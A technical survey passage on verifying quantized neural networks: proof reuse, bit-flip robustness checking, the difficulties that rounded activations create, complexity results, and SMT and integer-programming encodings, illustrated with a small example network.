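The method is sound because steps 2 and 3 both use the quantized weights. FANC uses the original proof only to guess the box, so a bad guess slows verification but can't produce a false proof. Because of step 4, FANC also proves at least as many properties as the verifier it builds on.

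How much time this saves depends on how many regions fit inside a template. If a fraction λ of them do, and the network has l layers of equal cost, the average region takes

λk + (1 − λ)l

layers of work instead of l. With seven layers, a template at layer 2 and λ = 0.99, that comes to 2.05 layers, or 3.4 times less work. Ugare and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.03 to 3.93 on a seven-layer digit classifier when up to three random pixels could change.

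The full test covered four networks, each with 16-bit floating-point, 16-bit integer and 8-bit integer weights. The engine converted the weights back to floating point before computing, so only the parameters were quantized. The attacks changed a patch of pixels, a few separate pixels, the brightness or the rotation of the image. FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ, with a median of 1.55, but these figures exclude the time to make the templates. With that time included, verifying the original network and one quantized version with FANC was 0.99 to 2.35 times as fast as running DeepZ twice.

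The 0.99 came from an 8-bit network for colour photos, whose activations differed from the original's much more than the other networks' did. Only 28% of its templates remained valid, compared with 54% for the two 16-bit versions. Coarser rounding leaves less of the old proof to reuse, so reuse is least certain to help with the low-bit formats that save the most memory.

FANC also gives no overall speed-up for the standard robustness property, in which every pixel may change a little. This property has too few regions per template to make up for the time spent creating the templates, whereas a patch attack on one digit image produces 729 regions that can share a few templates. For someone with one quantized network and one standard property per image, running the ordinary verifier again is simpler and just as fast.

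Later work by Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that reusing an existing template strategy without adjustment can slow verification down, even when templates can be shared. Their tool, FastCert, selects which layers should have templates and uses none if they are unlikely to help. It was 1.3 times as fast on average as an earlier template method.

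Randomized smoothing provides another kind of certificate that can be reused for a quantized network. It classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and takes the most common label, and the label counts determine how large an input change is safe. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) reuses the original network's certificate to certify the modified network with far fewer samples, which made certification up to 4.1 times as fast. The guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who relies on it has to deploy the noise and the voting as well.

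### When the parameters are not known

Everything so far assumes that the weights are fixed numbers. But an engineer may want a proof that covers every possible rounding within some tolerance before choosing a format, or a proof that still holds if memory faults on the device change the weights. The weight w is then unknown, as is the activation h, so the layer contains a nonlinear term w·h. A verifier that requires a constant coefficient for h can't handle this term directly.

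Such a proof also requires much more of the network. Suppose each hidden weight of the example network may move by up to δ, while the output weights stay exact. Then y = (w1 − 2w2)x, and w1 − 2w2 can be anything from −3δ to 3δ. The property holds for every such change only if δ is at most about 0.033. Rounding to a grid with scale 0.25 can move a weight by up to 0.125, so the general proof fails, even though the actual quantized weights give y = 0.

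Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, put the question to dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas. For a network f with original parameters p0, they ask whether

|f_p0(x) − f_p(x)| ≤ ε

for every input x in a range and every parameter list p in which no entry differs from p0 by more than δ. They tested a one-neuron classifier that guesses a cat's sex from its height and weight, and two networks with three hidden neurons that do the same for Olympic athletes.

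For the athlete network with ReLU, the reported maximum change in output falls from 0.166 at a tolerance of δ = 0.005 to 0.0825 at δ = 0.01. At least one of these values must be wrong, because the true maximum can't decrease as δ grows. The study is useful for its definitions, but it gives little reason to expect that a general nonlinear solver could handle networks of practical size.

#### Flipped memory bits

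Memory faults are easier to handle because each weight has only a few possible values. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes the stored parameters but not the input. One method is Rowhammer, in which the attacker repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of a memory chip until electrical leakage flips a bit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit weight stored as 85, which becomes −43 if its top bit flips.

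Flipping any one bit of the first weight makes the example network break the limit on y. The weight is stored as the 4-bit signed integer 2, or 0010 in binary. Flipping one bit gives 3, 0, 6 or −6, so the weight becomes 0.75, 0, 1.5 or −1.5 instead of 0.5. Even the smallest of these changes gives y = 0.75x − 0.5x = 0.25x, which breaks the limit for x above 0.4.

Each bit flip leaves an ordinary network with known weights, so an existing verifier could in principle check the resulting networks one by one, but this would take too many runs. A network with 100,000 8-bit parameters needs 800,000 runs to cover every single-bit flip. If the attacker can flip up to four bits of one parameter, each parameter has 162 possible changes, and the total rises to 16.2 million runs.

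BFAVerifier, the tool that Zhang and colleagues developed, checks many flips at once. It replaces the attacked weight with an interval that contains all its possible values and extends DeepPoly to handle that interval. The extension uses the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. If h ≥ 0 and the weight w lies between a and b, then

a·h ≤ w·h ≤ b·h,

which puts known constants in front of h again. The tool then inserts DeepPoly's linear bounds on h, choosing the upper or lower one according to the signs of a and b. An interval that contains both positive and negative weights gives looser bounds, so the tool treats the two signs separately. If it still can't prove the property, it keeps halving the interval, down to single values if necessary.

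A MILP solver then checks the parameters that remain unproved. Each possible value of a weight gets a binary variable, and exactly one of these variables in the whole network must be 1, so the solver considers one attack at a time. The product of a binary variable and an activation can be written with linear constraints, much like ReLU. For ReLU networks, this second stage makes the method complete.

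The networks in the study had 4-bit or 8-bit parameters and floating-point activations. In a comparison on randomly chosen parameters of 8-bit digit classifiers, checking each flip separately took about 488 hours on a graphics processor, and the interval method took about 15. The interval method saved less time with 4-bit parameters, taking 14 hours instead of 73, because there are fewer bits to flip. Both methods proved almost the same parameters safe.

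Proving that a whole network is safe is much harder, since one vulnerable parameter is enough for an attack. The table shows the results when an attacker could alter any single parameter. The row for the small digit classifiers, which had 30 to 250 hidden neurons, covers only a single bit flip on an unaltered image. The other rows include attacks of up to four flips, and the larger digit classifiers also had to tolerate small changes to the image.

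| 8-bit or 4-bit networks | Tasks | Proved safe by bounds | Proved safe by MILP | Successful attack found | No answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers, 8-bit | 120 | 47 | 4 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, 8-bit | 165 | 11 | 3 | 133 | 18 |
| Digit classifiers with 3 or 5 layers of 100 neurons, 4-bit and 8-bit | 720 | 592 | 20 | 20 | 88 |

In all 165 ACAS Xu tasks, the property held for the quantized network before any attack. Changing one parameter could break it in 133 of them, although on average, attacking at least 98% of the parameters provably could not. An ordinary proof therefore depends on the device's memory staying intact. The analysis can narrow down which parameters need protection, for example with error-correcting memory.

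The second stage runs out of time on wider networks. BFAVerifier couldn't finish verifying any of the digit classifiers with 512 or more neurons per layer within an hour, and one task on a network with three such layers took about 14 hours. BFAVerifier also assumes that the attacker changes only one parameter. If the attacker could change two, a network with 100,000 parameters would have about 5 billion pairs to check, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them efficiently to future work.

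## Why existing verifiers fail when activations are rounded

If an ordinary verifier ignores the rounding of activations, it can prove a property that the deployed network violates. If it models the rounding, it has many more cases to check, and its linear bounds become looser. Counterexamples also become harder to find, because the gradient, which normally shows how to change the input, is zero almost everywhere.

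### The example network with both kinds of rounding

The quantized hidden weights are 0.5 and 0.25, as before. The network now also rounds each activation to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Since 0.5x/0.25 = 2x and 0.25x/0.25 = x, the activations are

h1 = 0.25·round(2x) and h2 = 0.25·round(x),

and the output is

y = h1 − 2·h2 = 0.25(round(2x) − 2·round(x)).

At x = 0.3, 2x is 0.6, which rounds to 1, while x itself rounds to 0. The output is therefore 0.25, which breaks the limit of 0.1. The dequantized network, which has the same weights but doesn't round its activations, gives 0.15 − 2·0.075 = 0. The output takes only three values over the whole region:

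| Input | h1 | h2 | y | Is \|y\| ≤ 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.25 ≤ x < 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.5 ≤ x < 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| 0.75 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |

The property fails on half of the region because the two neurons step up at different inputs. Neuron h1 steps up at 0.25 and 0.75, and h2 steps up at 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the network rounds h1 up and h2 down, so they no longer cancel. A finer activation grid would fix this. With the same weights and an activation scale of s, the largest |y| is s, so the property holds when s is 0.1 or less.

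### Proofs about the wrong function

An ordinary verifier run on the dequantized network still proves y = 0, as in the previous section, but the device now computes a different function. The user can't detect this difference from the verifier's output, because the weights in the file are exactly the ones on the device. For this reason, Henzinger and colleagues call methods for standard networks unsound for quantized ones.

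A verifier that ignores rounding can also report a counterexample that the deployed network doesn't have. For example, suppose a network has a single hidden neuron h with weight 0.25 and output y = h, and the property requires y ≤ 0.1 for every x from 0 to 0.45. Without rounding, x = 0.42 gives y = 0.105, which violates the property. With rounding, round(x) is 0 throughout the region, so y is always 0 and the property holds. Running the deployed network on x = 0.42 would expose the error.

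### More cases to check

A ReLU has two linear pieces, so a verifier that splits on them considers at most two cases per neuron. A neuron with a k-bit activation can output up to 2^k values, each on its own flat step, which means up to 16 steps at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits.

Rounding also takes away the benefit of stable neurons. Both neurons in the example are always on, so the dequantized network needs no splitting. After rounding, h1 can take three values and h2 can take two, and four of the six combinations occur. A rounded neuron needs splitting unless its whole range rounds to one value.

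Each case is still easy on its own. Fixing h1 at 0.25, for example, just adds the linear constraint 0.25 ≤ x < 0.75. Fixing the step of every neuron in the first hidden layer determines every later value in the network, since that layer's outputs are then constants. But a first layer of 64 neurons with 6-bit activations has up to 64^64 = 2^384 combinations of steps, compared with 2^64 on-off patterns for ordinary ReLUs. Most of these combinations can't occur, but the verifier has to rule them out.

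Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, describe ReLU and quantized activations as staircase functions, in which every piece is either flat or has one fixed slope. A ReLU has two pieces, and a quantized activation has only flat pieces. Their mixed-integer formulation uses one binary variable for each piece, so the number of variables grows with the number of steps, although other encodings need fewer. Earlier techniques for tightening such formulations during the search didn't cover activations with more than three pieces.

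The jumps between steps cause a smaller difficulty. A mixed-integer program can only describe sets that include their boundaries, so this formulation allows both values at a jump. At x = 0.5 in the example network, it would allow h2 = 0 as well as h2 = 0.25. This can't lead the verifier to prove a false property, because the formulation still includes the true value, but it can produce a counterexample that the user can't reproduce by running the network.

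### Looser linear bounds

Linear bounds are exact for a stable ReLU neuron. Rounding turns the neuron's output into a step function, which no straight line can match, so there must be a gap between the upper and lower linear bounds even when the ReLU is stable. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* that linear relaxations are less suited to quantized networks for this reason.

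Debbas and colleagues work out the narrowest strip with parallel edges. Measured in grid steps, and for values inside the clipping range, it is

v − 1/2 ≤ round(v) ≤ v + 1/2.

With a scale of 0.25, half a step is 0.125. The bounds for the example network are therefore

0.5x − 0.125 ≤ h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.125

0.25x − 0.125 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.25x + 0.125.

The upper bound on y combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2:

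y ≤ (0.5x + 0.125) − 2(0.25x − 0.125) = 0.375.

The lower bound is −0.375 by the same calculation. The true extremes are 0.25 and −0.25, so a verifier using these bounds couldn't prove |y| ≤ 0.3, even though it's true. The x terms cancel as before, but the bounds don't capture the connection between the two rounding errors. An output of 0.375 would require the largest upward error in h1 and the largest downward error in h2 at the same input. The upward error is largest at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, while the downward error is largest only at inputs just below x = 0.5.

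The slack can grow from layer to layer. Suppose that each neuron's incoming weights have absolute values that add up to A, and that the activations in one layer are uncertain by e. The activations in the next layer are then uncertain by up to

A·e + s/2,

where the last term comes from that layer's own rounding. With A = 2 and s = 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.125 after one hidden layer, 0.375 after two and 0.875 after three. This is the worst case, in which all the errors push in the same direction. Methods that keep track of signs, such as zonotopes, can let some of them cancel. They do this by giving each rounding its own error variable, so the six layers of 50 neurons in an ACAS Xu network can add 300 variables to the original five inputs.

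Debbas and colleagues' experiments suggest that rounding isn't always the main source of looseness in the bounds. They bounded the difference between original and quantized ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. For one of the smaller input regions, the bounds were tighter at 10 bits than at 6, as expected if the size of the rounding steps mattered. For a region about three times as wide, the width of the zonotope bounds varied by less than 0.3% between 6, 8 and 10 bits. Most of the looseness there must have another source, probably the bends in the ReLU and the clip, which linear bounds also have to enclose.

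Interval bounds are exact for a single rounding step. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if v lies between l and u, round(v) lies between round(l) and round(u) and can equal either. In the example, though, interval bounds put y between −0.5 and 0.5, which is looser than the linear bounds, because they don't account for the shared input.

#### How clipping helps

Clipping limits how far the uncertainty can grow. An unsigned 4-bit activation with a scale of 0.25 can't exceed 15 × 0.25 = 3.75. Suppose loose bounds place a neuron's pre-activation between −20 and 50. An ordinary ReLU would pass a range of 0 to 50 to the next layer, while the clipped neuron passes at most 0 to 3.75. If the lower bound were above 3.75, the neuron's output would always be 3.75.

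The clip also adds a second bend to the function, which makes linear bounds less effective. Because of these two effects, Henzinger and colleagues chose interval analysis, which benefits from the cap and isn't affected by the bend. The cap helps only when it's tighter than the range the verifier has already found. If the only bound on each neuron is its full 4-bit range, the verifier usually can't prove anything of interest.

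### Gradients that are zero almost everywhere

In the table for the example network, y is constant on each row, and its slope is zero there but undefined at the three jumps. A gradient-based search starting at x = 0.2 therefore has no direction to move in, although the nearest counterexample is only 0.05 away.

This doesn't make a proof wrong. But many verifiers run a quick gradient search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because finding one makes the attempt unnecessary. If the search misses a counterexample for this reason, the verifier can spend hours trying to prove a false property. Someone who relies on the search alone may wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

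Training also follows gradients, so it has the same difficulty. Lechner and colleagues describe the usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. A counterexample search can use the same estimator, but it wouldn't help in the example network, because the slope without rounding is also 0.5 − 2·0.25 = 0. A later section covers better substitutes.

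### Robustness at different bit widths

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that neither robustness nor its failure is monotonic in the number of bits. A network that is robust at 6 bits may not be robust at 8, even if the original network is also robust.

The example begins with a small network whose weights are all multiples of 1/2. Every format in the comparison can store these weights exactly, so any difference between the versions of the network comes from the activations. On one path, an input of 3/2 passes through three neurons. The first multiplies it by 1/2, the second subtracts the result from 1, and the output neuron multiplies by 3/2. Each version rounds its results toward zero onto its grid, rather than to the nearest grid point.

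| Fractional bits | Grid spacing | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Exact arithmetic | None | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The output falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and then rises to 3/8. If the classifier's decision boundary is at 0.3, the version with two fractional bits labels this input differently from all the others. Rounding to the nearest point can have the same effect. With ties rounded up, 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 on the three grids.

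#### The experiment on digit images

To see how often this matters, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 10 outputs. They trained it in floating point and then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits, always keeping the input at 8 bits. For 300 test images they asked whether a change of at most one or two grey levels per pixel could alter the label. They answered this in three ways:

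- An SMT solver checked the exact integer arithmetic of each quantized network, which gave the correct answer.
- Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks in real arithmetic, checked the original network.
- A gradient attack adapted to quantized networks searched each version for counterexamples.

At least one method ran out of time on 56 images. The table gives the results as percentages of the other 244.

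| Bits | Correct label | Robust | Original robust, quantized attackable | Original attackable, quantized robust | Attackable, but the gradient search found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

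At 6 bits, a proof about the original network was wrong for a quarter of the images. The 6-bit network mislabelled 26.6% of the images without any attack, and the figures imply that the study counts these as attackable. Only 3.7% of the images had a correct label that an attack could change. So at least 21 of the 25 percentage points come from images that the network already mislabelled, which running it once on each image would have revealed. At 7 bits, the proof was wrong for 6.6% of the images, and up to 5.3 of those 6.6 points could be real attacks on correctly labelled images.

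Reluplex also checked the original weights rather than the dequantized ones, so the errors include the effect of rounding the weights. The experiment doesn't show how many errors would have remained if Reluplex had checked the quantized weights. Only the small network isolates the effect of rounding activations.

At 7 bits, the gradient search missed attacks on four images, the 1.6% in the last column. Mislabelled images need no attack, and only about 13 of the others had one to find, so the search missed nearly a third of those. It missed none at 10 bits or on the original network. This fits with the zero-gradient problem, since coarser steps are harder for a gradient search to handle.

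The share of robust images rises or stays the same as bits are added, but the robustness of individual images can be non-monotonic. Some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, and some attackable at 7 bits were robust at 8. A proof for one bit width therefore can't replace a proof for another.

Attacks don't always transfer either. Among the images where both the original and the quantized network could be attacked, the attack that Reluplex found failed on the quantized network for 6% at 7 bits and 20% at 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues infer that attacks on more precise networks must be more exact. But these percentages represent only about one and four images, so the increase could easily be chance.

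They also tested a property other than robustness, using a second network that predicts students' maths scores from personal details. The solver searched for the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 15 at 10 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. The effect of adding bits was monotonic here, so non-monotonic behaviour is not inevitable.

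### Worst-case cost

These problems may arise because verifying networks with rounded activations is fundamentally harder, or just because the tools are less developed. Complexity theory addresses this question by classifying computational problems according to how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Verification asks whether a counterexample exists, and the counterexample can serve as the certificate. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem's description, however long it takes. Every NP problem is in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if it's at least as difficult as every problem in the class,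 and complete if it also belongs to the class.

Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic when the conditions on the input and output are linear. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks with bit-vector specifications. Such a specification treats each output as a string of bits. It can apply AND, OR and NOT to strings bit by bit, and test whether two strings are equal.

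#### How the PSPACE-hardness proof works

The proof translates a problem known to be PSPACE-complete into a verification problem. That problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, for example

for every a there is a b such that a ≠ b,

where a and b are each 0 or 1. This formula is true, because b can be the opposite of a. In general, each "there is" variable can depend on the "for every" variables before it, so a proof that the formula is true needs a table listing the right choice for each combination. With k "for every" variables, a table can have 2^k entries.

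Henzinger and colleagues store a whole table in a single activation that is 2^k bits wide. Each bit position stands for one combination of the "for every" variables. The construction has three parts:

1. For each "for every" variable, a small sub-network outputs a fixed bit string that lists the variable's value in every combination.
2. For each "there is" variable, the network's input supplies a guessed table. A sub-network copies the table as often as needed to fill all 2^k positions, so that the choice can't depend on variables that come later in the formula.
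3. The output specification applies the formula to all positions at once with bitwise operations, then checks that every bit of the result is 1.

The network has an input that passes this check exactly when the formula is true. In the example, k = 1, so the strings have two bits. The string for a is 01, because a is 0 in the first combination and 1 in the second. The input can supply the table 10 for b. The two strings differ in both positions, so comparing them position by position gives 11, and the formula is true.

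With the order reversed, the formula is true only if some b differs from every a. The table for b has one entry, because nothing comes before b, and copying that entry gives 00 or 11. Comparing these with 01 gives 01 or 10. Neither is 11, so the formula is false.

The sub-networks can build these strings by shifting, adding and subtracting numbers, which quantized networks already do. A sub-network has to build even the string of 2^k ones, because writing it into the specification would take too much space.

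The translation is short only because it writes the bit width as an ordinary number. With 30 "for every" variables, the activations would be 2^30 bits wide, but the description only has to include the ten-digit number 1,073,741,824. No chip uses activations that wide, so the proof doesn't show that verifying 8-bit networks is PSPACE-hard.

#### Where the extra difficulty comes from

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to the quantized network, because checking a bit-vector specification on its own is only an NP problem. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute it to the richer specification language. Their results, in the table below, support neither explanation by itself.

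| What the verifier receives | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| A network in exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | Not studied |
| A network that is already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A full-precision network and a fixed-point bit width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| A full-precision network and a floating-point format with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
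| A full-precision network and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

Changing from linear to bit-vector specifications doesn't raise the complexity class of verifying an already quantized network. Each weight takes as many bits to write down as the format is wide, so the width can't be exponentially larger than the network's description. A possible counterexample is therefore short, and a computer can check it by running the network and evaluating the specification. This works for both kinds of specification, as long as they are fast to evaluate.

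The complexity class rises only when the specification is about bits and the bit width is a separate input, written in a compact notation that allows enormous widths. The specification language is therefore only part of the explanation. Henzinger and colleagues partly anticipated the objection, noting that their logic is more expressive than the linear conditions people usually verify.

The entries for linear specifications with a separate bit width deserve some caution. Their proof assumes that rounding the network to the given width takes polynomial time, which isn't obvious when the width can be exponential. It also relies on a theorem about exact linear constraints, although the network rounds its results. The result for already quantized networks has neither weakness, and it's the one that applies to most deployed models.

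Quantization doesn't make verification easier in the worst case. The standard proof of NP-hardness builds a network from the weights 0, 1 and 1/2, which even coarse formats can represent exactly.

Alsmann and colleagues also show that PSPACE is enough for fixed-point arithmetic. Their method processes very wide numbers one bit at a time, starting with the least significant, and stores only the carries, the state of the rounding and which neurons are active. The carries don't grow with the bit width, so the method needs little memory. Adding floating-point numbers with different exponents requires lining them up first, which may mean storing a long stretch of bits, so the exact complexity class is still unknown when the exponent can have any width.

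The shape of the input also affects the complexity class. Chernobrovkin and colleagues count a bit width of n as n towards the problem size, because real widths are small. Even so, verifying quantized graph networks is PSPACE-complete if each node only collects information from its neighbours, and harder if a layer can also sum over the whole graph. The problem is this hard because a counterexample can be a graph of any size. If the user limits the number of nodes, the search for a counterexample becomes NP-complete again.

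#### Why complexity classes don't predict solver times

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks with linear specifications are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. NP-completeness doesn't establish this, because two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time to solve. For example, 20 ReLU neurons have about a million on-off patterns to check, while 20 neurons with 8-bit activations have 2^160, or about 10^48, combinations of activation values. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the complexity class doesn't distinguish between them.

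Complexity classes also describe the hardest inputs, while a solver's actual time depends on how many cases it can rule out at once. In Giacobbe and colleagues' experiment, just regrouping the additions in the formula cut the median time at 6 bits from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes, without changing the problem or its complexity class.

A quantized network can even be easier to verify than its real-valued version. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, their solver proved the network robust on 99% of the tested images, while Reluplex failed on the real-valued version because of numerical instability. At 7 bits and above, their solver timed out on every image.

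## Exact verification when activations are quantized

An exact verifier turns the quantized network's arithmetic, including every rounding and clip, into constraints and uses a general-purpose solver to check whether any input violates the property. If the constraints match what the device computes, verification is sound and, given enough time, complete. Most tools write the constraints either as operations on strings of bits, for an SMT solver, or as linear inequalities over integers, for an integer programming solver. These solvers can settle many questions about networks with around a hundred hidden neurons, and some about networks ten times that size if the inputs may change only a little.

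### Writing a layer as operations on bits

Henzinger and colleagues describe a neuron whose inputs x_j, weights w_j and bias b are all integers. To get its output, the device

1. multiplies and adds in a wide register, a = Σ w_j·x_j + b;
2. shifts a right by k places, which divides it by 2^k and drops the remainder;
3. clips the result to the range from 0 to 2^N − 1.

The lower limit of 0 also implements ReLU. Each step is a standard operation on bit vectors (strings of bits with a fixed length), so the formula can reproduce the device's arithmetic exactly. Because the device divides by shifting, this version only covers networks whose rescaling factors are powers of two. A plain shift by k bits rounds down, but adding 2^(k−1) to the sum first makes it round to the nearest integer, with ties going up.

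The example network needs an integer input to fit this form. Let a whole number X from 0 to 16 stand for x = X/16. The stored hidden weights are 2 and 1. With n1 and n2 for the integers that represent h1 and h2 on the grid of 0.25, and >> for a right shift, the hidden layer becomes

n1 = (2X + 8) >> 4 and n2 = (X + 8) >> 4.

For X = 5 (x = 0.3125), the two sums are 18 and 13. In binary, 18 is 10010, and dropping the last four bits leaves 1. Doing the same to 13 (1101) leaves 0. The output is 0.25·(1 − 2·0) = 0.25, so X = 5 is a counterexample to |y| ≤ 0.1.

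If quick searches fail, the SMT solver turns every bit into a true-or-false variable and every addition and multiplication into the logic circuit a chip would use for it. This is called bit-blasting. A SAT solver then decides whether any assignment of the variables makes the resulting formula true. A layer with thousands of multiplications produces a very large formula, and much of the research in this area tries to shrink it.

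### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues first compute an interval for every neuron, using the clip to keep the intervals from growing. They then simplify the formula in three ways.

The clip has separate cases for values below 0, above the maximum and in between. The formula can omit any case that a neuron's interval rules out. In the example network, n1 is always between 0 and 2, so a 4-bit clip to the range 0 to 15 never changes it and can be omitted. A neuron whose interval lies below 0 becomes the constant 0. The whole clip can safely be omitted when the lower bound is at least 0 and the upper bound is at most 2^N − 1, but the paper prints these two bounds the other way round. Implementing the rule as printed would remove the ReLU from neurons that need it.

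**Minimal bit widths.** A sum of n products of k-bit numbers can need up to 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits, which is 19 bits for 64 inputs and 6-bit numbers. If the intervals bound the sum between −500 and 900, 11 bits are enough, since an 11-bit signed integer covers −1024 to 1023.

**Shared multiplications.** When weights have few bits, a neuron that feeds many others will often use the same weight twice. In an 8-bit network, any two weights have about a 0.4% chance of being equal if all values are equally likely. The tool sorts a neuron's outgoing weights by size and looks for products it can reuse. Equal weights give the same product, and opposite weights give products with opposite signs. If one weight is a power of two times another, its product is a shifted copy of the other's, as 2X is X shifted left by one place in the example network.

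### How well the bit-vector method works

Henzinger and colleagues tested local robustness on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, 10 outputs and 6-bit numbers. The baseline was the earlier encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues, run with two SAT solvers. The table gives the number of images each method settled. The radius is the number of grid steps by which each pixel may change.

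| Radius | Images | Baseline with Lingeling | Baseline with CaDiCaL | With the simplifications (CaDiCaL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time for a settled image was 5 seconds with the improved method, down from 8,803 seconds for the baseline with Lingeling and 2,798 with CaDiCaL. The paper's claimed gain of three orders of magnitude holds against Lingeling, but the gain is about 560-fold when both methods use CaDiCaL. That figure probably understates the gain, because the baseline's median includes only the easier images that it could settle. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photos, the improved method settled 87% of the images at radius 1 and 41% at radius 4, compared with 51% and none for the better baseline.

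It is unclear which network these figures describe. The paper gives 52,650 parameters, which matches two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. But in *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) list the digit classifier published by Henzinger and colleagues as having a single hidden layer of 64. When they ran the SMT tool on that classifier, it settled 100%, 94%, 73% and 55% of the images at radii 1 to 4, nearly the same as in the original study. On a network with layers of 64 and 32 that they had trained themselves, it settled 42%, 6%, 0% and 0%. It is therefore safer to treat the original figures as results for the smaller network.

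To find out which simplification mattered, Henzinger and colleagues switched off one part at a time and repeated the digit test.

| Version | Settled, out of 391 | Total time for settled images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without minimal bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without dead-branch removal | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| Without interval bounds | 107 | 126.0 hours |

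Nearly all of the gain comes from removing dead branches, which depends on the bounds. The other two simplifications may do harm on their own. With only those two on, the tool settled 88 images, while the plain baseline with the same SAT solver settled 115. The SMT solver, Boolector, tries a quick local search before bit-blasting. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that this search is probably less effective because narrower variables and shared products link more of the formula together.

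### Writing a layer as whole-number inequalities

Integer linear programming (ILP) represents each activation as an integer variable rather than as individual bits. The only difficulty is expressing rounding and clipping with linear inequalities.

#### Rounding

Let v be a neuron's value before rounding, measured in grid steps, and n the whole number it rounds to. With ties rounded up, n is the whole number for which n − 0.5 ≤ v < n + 0.5. Rearranging gives two inequalities:

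n − v ≤ 0.5

v − n < 0.5.

The two inequalities confine n to a half-open interval of length 1, which contains exactly one integer. Both are linear because v is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant.

Solvers usually accept ≤ but not <, so Huang and colleagues replace the second inequality with v − n ≤ 0.5 − ε for a small constant ε. In one of QVIP's examples, v is always a whole number divided by 16, so any positive ε below 1/16 has the same effect as the strict inequality. If ε is too large, some value of v just below n + 0.5 has no whole number n that satisfies the constraints. The model then excludes the input that produces it, and if that input was a counterexample, the solver may prove a false property. Setting ε to zero is safer because, as explained earlier, allowing both values at a tie can't lead to a false proof.

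#### The example network

In grid steps, the values before rounding are 2x and x. Because x is a real number here, no positive ε is small enough for every input, so the inequalities below allow both values at a tie. The complete program is

0 ≤ x ≤ 1

n1 − 0.5 ≤ 2x ≤ n1 + 0.5

n2 − 0.5 ≤ x ≤ n2 + 0.5

n1 − 2·n2 ≥ 1,

with n1 and n2 whole numbers. The last line is the violated property. The output is y = 0.25·(n1 − 2·n2), always a multiple of 0.25, so y exceeds 0.1 exactly when n1 − 2·n2 is at least 1. A second program with n1 − 2·n2 ≤ −1 covers outputs below −0.1.

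The solver can return x = 0.3, n1 = 1, n2 = 0. We can check by hand that 2x = 0.6 is between 0.5 and 1.5, x = 0.3 is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 1 − 0 ≥ 1. The output is 0.25, the same violation as before.

The whole-number requirement can also make a proof easier. Linear bounds could only show |y| ≤ 0.375 for this network, too loose to prove |y| ≤ 0.3. In the integer program, y > 0.3 means n1 − 2·n2 > 1.2, and therefore n1 − 2·n2 ≥ 2 because n1 and n2 are whole numbers. But the rounding inequalities give n1 ≤ 2x + 0.5 and n2 ≥ x − 0.5, so n1 − 2·n2 is at most 1.5, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for y < −0.3, so the solver proves the property without splitting into cases.

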